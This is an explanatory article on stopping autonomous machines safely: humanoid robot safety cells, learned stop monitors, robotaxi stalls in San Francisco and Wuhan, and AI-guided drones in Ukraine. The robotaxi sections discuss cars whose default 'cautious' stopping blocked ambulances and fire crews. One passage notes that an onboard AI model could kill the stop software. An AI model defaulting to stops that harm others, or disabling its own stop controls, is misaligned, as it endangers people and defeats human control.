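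The engineers surrounded a humanoid robot with types of safety equipment that can already be certified. They wanted to find out exactly where certification fails, rather than to close the gap. The robot, a Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor blocked most of the perimeter, and a light curtain covered the open side.

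The robot stops if anything, including the robot itself, breaks the beams, or if someone presses an emergency stop button. The beam sensors and the button are wired to a safety controller, an industrial computer built to detect its own faults. The controller sends the stop command by radio, using a protocol that numbers the messages, checks them for errors and runs a watchdog timer. A program on the robot's computer receives the command and tells the walking software to come to a balanced stand. If the radio link fails, the timer runs out and the robot also stands still.

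The robot stays stopped until someone clears the area, releases the button if it was pressed, and acknowledges the stop at a control panel. This manual reset follows ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, which prohibits a machine from restarting by itself after a stop. ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives users of its arms the same advice. In the Siemens cell, the light curtain provides most of the protection because it works without anyone having to notice the danger.

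The robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it when obstacles were nearby. The engineers left the scanner out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the rest of the robot.

### A stop that takes about a second

The study breaks the response into steps, using a mixture of measurements, equipment settings and manufacturers' figures.

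| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects someone | 11 |
| The signal reaches the safety controller | 4–10 |
| The safety controller decides | 15–40 |
| The radio message arrives | 30–39 normally, 192 at most |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 |
| The robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 |

The engineers estimate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which is the total with a normal radio delay. If a message took as long as the watchdog allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. In both cases, the robot's own stop takes most of the time, and its duration varies with where the robot is in its stride.

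The response time determines how far the light curtain must be from the danger. The standard formula, from ISO 13855, is

distance = K × T + C,

where K is a person's approach speed, T is the response time and C allows for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a 1.1-second response needs 1.76 metres before adding C. That is longer than the workspace's shorter side. The robot can also walk towards the curtain while the person walks towards the robot, so the engineers restricted its route and speed.

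The engineers planned eight kinds of test, including people crossing the light curtain while the robot walked or picked up the cube. They have reported complete trials only for lost communication. They broke the connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have about a 28% chance of passing all 12 trials. They left the rate of needless stops and a full set of stopping distances to a later study.

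### What the engineers couldn't certify

Engineers can calculate how often the whole chain of an ordinary emergency stop will fail dangerously. For a Siemens reference design, the total is 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 136 million hours. The two contactors that cut the power, which are the last link in the chain, account for 1.45 of the 7.35.

In the humanoid cell, a receiving program on an ordinary computer and the robot maker's proprietary balancing software take the place of contactors. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for either, so the overall rate for the chain is unknown, however reliable the light curtain is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* does not claim certification for the complete system.

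Stopping a humanoid robot more abruptly isn't necessarily safer, because it can push the robot past the point where its software can recover its balance. Even after the robot has stopped and is standing still, a software crash or failed sensor could make it fall onto someone who had walked up to help.

The program that receives the stop command runs on the same onboard computer as the balancing software, so one crash could disable both. An onboard AI model with permission to end programs on that computer could also disable both. A separate computer for balancing and stopping would remove that weakness, but someone would still have to show that the balancing software was reliable.

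A lower posture might reduce the danger of cutting a humanoid's power, because a kneeling robot has less far to fall. Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid in September 2026 that it designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If its knees and feet gave it a wide enough base, it might even stay up without power, which would make stopping it more like stopping an ordinary machine.

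### Predicting whether a stop would succeed

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict at which moments a humanoid can stop safely. They used a Unitree G1 that picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it to another spot and released it.

They define the safety of a stop as a probability:

V(x) = the chance that a stop begun in state x succeeds.

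The state x covers the robot's posture and motion. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a set stopping posture within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't, or forcing a joint past its limit. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a threshold chosen by the designer.

The stopping posture is an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a default position beside the body. A fallback controller, also trained, moves the robot into this posture from any starting position. The controller has no information about the surroundings, so it can keep the robot balanced and still swing an arm into the conveyor. In simulation, most failed stops happened this way.

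Collecting examples of failed stops on a real robot would wreck it, so the researchers used a simulator. They first recorded the real robot doing its task while an augmented-reality headset overlaid virtual objects, so that any collisions would be virtual. The simulator then recreated individual moments from the recording, ran the fallback controller from each one and labelled the result safe or unsafe. The monitor they tested on the robot used data from 40 real runs, and the simulation experiments used data from 400 simulated starting points.

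Most moments in a task are easy to classify, so labelling them all wastes effort. The PRISM method starts with a few runs, finds where the monitor makes its worst errors, and takes more samples there in the next round.

| Test | Sampling | Runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
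| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |

PRISM needed about 40% fewer labelled states for similar accuracy in simulation. In a hardware test on five runs not used to train it, the monitor missed about 6% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones. The researchers prefer false alarms to missed warnings, since a missed warning can destroy the robot. The labels for this test apparently also came from simulated stops. If so, the result is good evidence that the monitor can interpret a real robot's movements, but weaker evidence that a real stop would have turned out as the simulator predicted.

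In the evenly sampled training data, the stop failed from about 29% of the states in simulation and 35% of those recorded on the real robot. Someone who pressed the button at a random moment would therefore have had roughly a one-in-three chance of causing a collision or a fall. The 12 successful stops in the Siemens cell, which used the same model of robot for a similar task, are compatible with this result because those trials measured whether the robot stayed upright, and a robot can stay upright but still hit something with its arm.

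A monitor could also trigger the stop before the robot enters a state where it can't stop safely. But most of the risky moments came when the robot picked up or put down the object, so a monitor that prevented all of them would keep the robot from doing its job. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures to improve the fallback controller, or adding a movement that first brings the robot back to a state where it can stop safely. They have not yet connected the monitor to anything that would stop the robot.

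### When the stop is itself a learned model

The Simplex design relies on a simple fallback controller, but this humanoid's fallback controller and monitor are learned, as is the controller that does the task. Learning helps robots balance. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Taylor that robots recover from stumbles because they have "done it a million times in simulation". A learned controller that usually keeps the robot upright is much better than cutting the power, which will almost certainly make it fall.

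However, one unfamiliar condition can make several learned components fail at once. Sun and colleagues tested a monitor on simulated floors with more grip than usual. The robot's feet could no longer slip slightly as it braked, so it sometimes tipped over their edges. Unsafe states rose from 30.5% to 36.8% of the total, while the share of them that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Multiplying the unsafe share by the share the monitor missed gives the proportion of all states in which a stop would fail without warning. This nearly tripled, from 3.4% to 9.3%, because the fallback controller and the monitor both performed worse.

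The researchers can also make the monitor more cautious. At the most cautious setting they report, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but misjudged 38% of safe ones as unsafe. They argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four reliability grades for safety equipment. But according to the Siemens feasibility study, three of whose authors also worked on the monitor, such a monitor can reduce risk, but a data-driven one can't by itself supply the evidence needed for certification.

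The modest view is more convincing because the monitor scored 94.1% on the real robot, and its accuracy dropped on a floor it hadn't trained on. A certifier would also need to know how often the sensors and the computer fail, which a test of predictions doesn't measure.

A contactor works whatever software the robot runs, but anyone who can alter the balancing software, including the manufacturer through an update, can change what happens when someone presses the stop button. The balancing software, the fallback controller and the monitor therefore need to be isolated from the onboard model, as on the Pisa rover.

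### A standard for robots that must balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots.

ISO is developing a safety standard for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1*, the comment period on a working draft closed in June 2025. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, says the project began in July 2025 and will take three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the standard as a committee draft under review, so a wider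 vote on the text is normally still to come. DIN's *Robotics* shows that Germany's standards body began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It won't cover a humanoid in a home kitchen, although ISO points to other standards for such robots. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, will follow.

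An IEEE study group spent 18 months looking for gaps in existing standards and called for new tests of stability and of how robots fall, according to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. The Robot Report wrote that in 2025 Prather expected finished standards in another 18 to 36 months. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

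China plans to deploy humanoids before most of its own standards are ready. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028. A government programme that began in June aims for regular use in selected settings and the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. 新华网 reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a week-long consultation on whether to develop mandatory standards, including ones for humanoids' mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation concerns proposed projects, so it doesn't settle how a humanoid must stop.

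### ThreeHalves and its air-locked joints

Satyress, a two-person startup in California, wants its rescue robot to have a stop that doesn't depend on software. The robot, ThreeHalves, has four legs and a human-like upper body, and Satyress intends it for forestry and wildfire work. The company says the robot weighs about 240 pounds (109 kg) and is just under seven feet tall. According to FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves*, an operator will steer it with a joystick while the robot keeps its own balance.

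*Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that, according to Satyress's website, the robot has fail-safe brakes and pin locks that immobilise it if a system fails. Air pressure keeps the locks open, so losing pressure locks every joint. The robot also has an emergency stop button on its body, but pressing it means coming within reach of a machine that may be holding a chainsaw. The company therefore also publicises physical weak points that a bystander could damage as a last resort. A representative explained in The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top* that nobody can guarantee software will never have a control problem.

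If the locks work as Satyress describes, neither a crashed program nor an onboard model, if someone later added one, could keep them open after the air had gone. The joints would also stay locked without power. Locking the joints is much more practical on a robot with four legs than on a humanoid with two, because it can stand like a table when locked, as long as its weight is between its feet. It could still topple if the locks engaged on a steep slope or during a fast turn. Any bystander can trigger the stop, so a vandal could too, and an accidental leak could leave the robot stuck in the path of a fire.

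The robot's shape limits where it can go. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* reports that the robot's horns are too wide for standard pedestrian doors and that it can't turn round in a standard hallway. The company told The Debrief only that the horns slow the robot considerably at a door and that larger ones would keep it out altogether. Unlike DJI's no-fly zones, this kind of limit can't disappear in a software update, though an owner could presumably remove the horns.

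All of this is still a design. Satyress's founder calls ThreeHalves a "half-built robot", the company has published no video of it moving, and any commercial version is more than two years away. Even then, the ISO standard might not cover the robot, because the operator alone is supposed to decide where it goes and how fast.

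## Driverless cars that stop in the road

A driverless car is easier to stop than a humanoid robot, because it stands on four wheels and its brakes can hold it still. The difficulty is where it stops, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, and another driver can hit it from behind.

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, steer and brake using onboard computers, so they don't need a network connection for ordinary driving, but they use one to get help. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a team of people who answer questions from its cars in particular situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California calls such people remote assistants. They can give a car information, advice or a new goal, but they don't steer or brake it, as a remote driver would. A car that can't reach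 a remote assistant can still drive, but its software may make it stop and wait for an answer.

### What counts as a safe stop

The safe state for a driverless car is called the minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't mention location, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a busy road can meet it. The department's rules for commercial services, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a company to describe how its car will stop safely after a failure, including how it will move away from active lanes "to the extent practicable".

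In SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels, a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over when it can't cope, while a level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing to add to the standard a minimum that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He says that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. That would be awkward for a robotaxi company, because the person who takes over at level 3 normally sits in the driver's seat, and a robotaxi has nobody there.

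A rule against ever stopping in a lane would be too strict. If a car's cameras have failed, crossing two lanes to reach the kerb may be more dangerous than stopping with the hazard lights on. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for such stops. A person who suddenly couldn't see might also stop in the lane, but wouldn't normally sit at a junction for twenty minutes because the traffic lights were out.

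### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits until someone answers.

This worked most of the time. Waymo's first detailed account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a later filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their normal number, answers slowed, and some cars stood at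 junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops in which a car stood still for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. It cautions that some had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so most of the cars were evidently still able to drive.

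According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

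Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Even a modest shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes. If requests then fall to 18 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only two a minute and takes another 100 minutes to clear. A real backlog would grow more slowly as it got longer, because waiting cars don't send new requests from other junctions.

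Answering the requests in the wrong order can make the delays worse. Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting.

Before Waymo explained the backlog, Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless links, or that their software might have rejected the assistants' recommendations. Waymo's filing doesn't support either explanation, but both could matter in another incident. The blackout did disrupt mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If an earthquake cut those networks completely, hiring more assistants wouldn't help, because their answers couldn't reach the cars.

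### A hundred cars at once in Wuhan

Cars in San Francisco got stuck one by one as they met dark traffic signals, but in Wuhan, China, a large group of cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer in a video cited by Reuters (2026) put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

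One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic next to him. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. It could evidently still move by then, so a mechanical breakdown probably hadn't kept it in the lane.

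Other passengers had mixed results with the same emergency equipment. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one reached an agent within seconds of pressing the SOS button and got out. The system hung up on another each time he pressed the button, and he had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

The police gave the cause only as a "system failure", based on preliminary findings, and said the investigation was continuing. Others gave a more specific explanation, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested trouble with cloud communication or a weakness in the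 system's algorithms. By July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was stating as fact that an interrupted cloud connection had triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, but it cited no official finding. In early September Baidu still had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily.

The cloud explanation is plausible and fits the message Lu heard. But a faulty software or map update sent to every car could also stop many of them at once, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

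A fault that stops many cars at once is much harder to clear up than the same number of separate failures. In a fleet of 1,000 cars where each car gets stuck independently once every 1,000 hours, about one car gets stuck each hour, and a few recovery crews can keep up. If a common fault instead stops 100 cars together once every 100 hours, the average is still one car an hour. A safety record that counts stops per car per hour would therefore look the same, even though the company now needs 100 crews on the same evening.

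If the cars did stop because they lost contact with their servers, their designers had chosen a poor rule for handling a lost link. Drones often return or land when their link fails, and the equivalent for a car would be to drive to the next safe place to park. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Stopping in place also creates a security risk, because anyone who could cut a fleet off from its servers could block a city's main roads.

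### The Cruise car that pulled over

Moving to the roadside can itself hurt someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it moved toward the roadside.

In a recall the following month, Cruise told federal regulators that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and so tried to pull the car out of traffic. The revised software would have kept the car where it was.

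The car would have been safer staying where it had stopped than trying to leave the lane. Leaving the lane is usually right after a minor collision, and California's rules encourage it, but the car must be able to detect what is around and underneath it. A collision can damage sensors or put a person where the sensors can't detect them, so a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk relies on the car's perception when it is least reliable. A stationary car relies on perception much less, which is an argument for checking that nobody is in the way before the car moves again, even if it blocks traffic in the meantime.

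California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

### Is stopping the cautious choice?

Robotaxi companies defend these stops as cautious. Waymo says its cars wait for confirmation to avoid entering a junction when they shouldn't, and that it set up the procedure out of "an abundance of caution" when its service was new. An unnamed industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said the cars that stopped in Wuhan had probably met an unexpected condition and run a safety check, and that stopping was a deliberate protective strategy.

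The argument for stopping is convincing for a single car. If an assistant answers within a few seconds, waiting does almost no harm, while driving into a junction at the wrong moment could kill someone. Waiting does more harm when many cars wait for a long time. Suppose that crossing a dark junction without confirmation caused a crash once in 10,000 crossings. Over 7,000 crossings, that would be 0.7 crashes on average, probably at low speed because the cars stop first. The city would have to weigh that risk against an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, fire crews stuck on their way to a fire, and any crashes the stationary cars caused.

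The crash rate in that example is invented, and outsiders can't easily replace it with a real one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff the company had for each car. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its cars were too cautious or whether it had too few remote staff.

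The software in each car can detect its own uncertainty about a junction, but it may have no information about the 200 other cars in the queue or the ambulance three streets away. So somebody who can see the whole fleet has to decide when waiting has become the greater risk.

### What Waymo and China changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly rise, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. Waymo told the March hearing that it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

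These changes should help in the next blackout. They are less reassuring for a kind of emergency that Waymo hasn't faced, when the cars might again all become unsure at once. The blackout marking presumably has to reach the cars over the link, so it would do little for a car that had already lost contact.

A few weeks after the Wuhan failure, Chinese authorities suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide. Citing Bloomberg, Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that companies couldn't enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* adds that the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies fell. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorisations were back in force by late July. Apollo Go returned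 to three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August, after four months without service in the city.

A draft national standard completed in June may matter more in the long run. According to ifeng, it would require a car to respond reasonably using only its onboard system when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. The standard would be mandatory, but in July it was still awaiting approval. If it takes effect in that form, a company could no longer justify stopping in a fast lane by a lost connection alone, though a lot would depend on what inspectors accepted as reasonable.

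### California's rules for stopped cars

California's new rules took effect in stages after 28 April 2026. They require a company to monitor the link to each car, using a redundant communications network, and to describe what the car can do if the link fails. Unlike the Chinese draft, the rules largely let the company choose how the car responds.

Since 1 July, companies have also had specific duties towards police, fire and ambulance crews. Most of these duties depend on a working link to the car.

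| Duty | If the car has lost its link |
|---|---|
| Staff answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds | They can talk to the caller but can't command the car |
| A voice device lets crews near the car reach staff within 30 seconds | It probably doesn't work, if it uses the same link |
| Staff can immobilise the car, let crews move it, or make it move as crews direct | They can't send the car a command |
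| The company orders its fleet out of an area within two minutes of an official request | The order doesn't arrive |
| If the car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to stop or move the car | It can still work, if it needs no remote approval |

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars inside the area must leave, but they have no deadline for doing so. A car stuck at a dark junction could therefore remain in front of a fire station even though its owner had met the time limit. The California DMV statement of reasons explains that the department reworded its definition of the areas that cars must leave after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law behind it.

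The state can now also impose milder penalties, ordering a company to run a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller area. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The milder penalties make the state more likely to act before someone is badly hurt.

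Companies must now report "immobilisations", but the term covers only stops in an active lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it away, in person or remotely. At most about 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would count, because in the rest the car eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission collects figures on every stop of two minutes or more, including those where the car drove on, but Waymo says the figures in its regular reports are confidential.

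City officials still object to recovering the companies' stranded cars. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained at the March hearing that her crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into and move a driverless car stranded near a grass fire, according to Senator Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

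The senator's bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It allows local fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires operators to provide stronger support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). The fines give companies a reason to pay for enough staff and recovery crews, but they apply only after half an hour, which is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

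A June version of the bill was stricter about the cars themselves. It would have given companies five minutes to move an obstructing car that could still drive, and 30 minutes if it needed a tow or a field crew. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have required every driverless car to have a manual override that lets emergency crews and tow operators switch the car off or put it in neutral and push it. This override is the most useful control in a blackout because it can work without the phone network, the company's staff or the car's driving software. It has to be simple enough for a firefighter to use in a hurry, but that also makes it easier for a thief or a prankster to use.

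## Armed drones with no radio link and mines that must disarm themselves

A robotaxi company wants to stay in contact with its cars because a stuck car costs it money, but whoever launches an armed drone may prefer one that nobody can contact, since an enemy could jam or imitate any recall signal. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators say it had no antenna and that onboard software chose its target.

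Armies have long used weapons they can't recall, such as landmines scattered from aircraft or artillery. In 1996, governments agreed that these mines must destroy or disable themselves after a set time. No treaty sets a similar rule for drones.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, describes an attack by a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Russian operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

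The drone did not reach its target. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), it failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The immediate cause was therefore a flying error, not a mistake in recognising a target, although the intended target was also civilian.

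Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones had already killed Russian soldiers without human oversight during a test in mid-2024. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, though Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

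### What the investigators found

Ukrainian experts examined debris from this attack and from other Molniya strikes on the city. Their findings support different parts of the story.

| Reported finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | Nobody steered them by radio |
| None of the group of about six was transmitting | Nobody was watching through their cameras by radio |
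| They carried small Nvidia computers | They could run image-recognition software |
| The computer held pictures of the terrain | They could navigate by camera |
| The code showed which kinds of object to attack | Their makers built them to pick a target |

The evidence that no pilot was in control is strong, but it doesn't show that AI chose the target. As DroneXL points out, a drone can also fly to stored coordinates using decades-old technology. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for the Nvidia computer, but the drone could have used it to navigate to a fixed point by comparing the view below with its terrain pictures.

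The claim that the drone picked its own target therefore rests mainly on its code. Ukrainian officials say they could read the code because the computer's memory wasn't encrypted. If they have described it correctly, the code is direct evidence of what the makers built the drone to do. However, the description comes from one side in a war, and no independent analysis of the code seems to have appeared.

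Times reporters saw the remains of two AI-guided drones that had not exploded and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the Times article.

The propane tank is the least certain part of the account, because the drone crashed before reaching one. DroneXL cites a CNN report that Russian drones hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in 24 days that July, so a strike on a petrol station is weak evidence of what was guiding the drone.

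The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia told the Times that it is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The company doesn't sell it in Russia but said resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia also says it can't track each device after sale. The proposals for chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed wouldn't have changed this, since they mostly concern far larger chips in data centres.

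### Autonomous or preprogrammed?

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". This is compatible with the officials' account. People chose the petrol station and the kinds of object to look for, and left the software to find one.

Whether that makes the drone autonomous depends on the definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

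Under those definitions, the Molniya might count as semi-autonomous if its operators had chosen the tanks at that one station and the software only homed in on them. It would be autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across. The published findings don't show which is true.

The distinction hardly matters for stopping the drone in flight, because its operators made all their decisions before launch and could not change them afterwards.

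### Why nobody could call it back

Jamming the control signal can't stop a drone that has no radio receiver. A lost-link rule wouldn't help either, because it takes effect only when an existing link drops.

The sender also cannot recall a drone that has no radio link, because the drone cannot receive the order, however well it is signed. A drone that flies 20 kilometres at 25 metres per second is in the air for more than 13 minutes. In that time a ceasefire could begin or a bus full of passengers could stop beside the target, and the sender could learn of either and still be unable to call off the attack.

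Some drones in this war trail a fibre-optic cable that carries a pilot's commands. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the pilot can still turn the drone away at the last moment. But the cable limits the drone's range, and the drone needs a pilot, and Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets.

Once a drone with no radio or cable is in the air, it flies until an onboard rule ends the flight, it hits an obstacle, its battery runs out or someone destroys it. An empty battery doesn't make the explosives safe. Ukrainian officials say some of the AI-guided drones that Russia tested failed to explode and stayed intact, and anyone who finds one has to assume it could still go off. Landmines pose the same danger on a much larger scale.

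### The rule for scattered mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or comes near it. An army can map, fence off and later collect the mines it lays by hand. It can do little of this with remotely delivered mines, because aircraft, rockets or artillery shells scatter them over an area and nobody knows exactly where each one lies.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN-backed treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers. In 1996, governments amended its protocol on mines to require two safeguards in every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine. The first is self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up, and at most 10% of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because a part it needs, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out. With both safeguards,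 at most 1 mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct and the backup independently fails in 1% of cases, the share still working is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Out of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 could still be dangerous after a month, and about 10 after four months.

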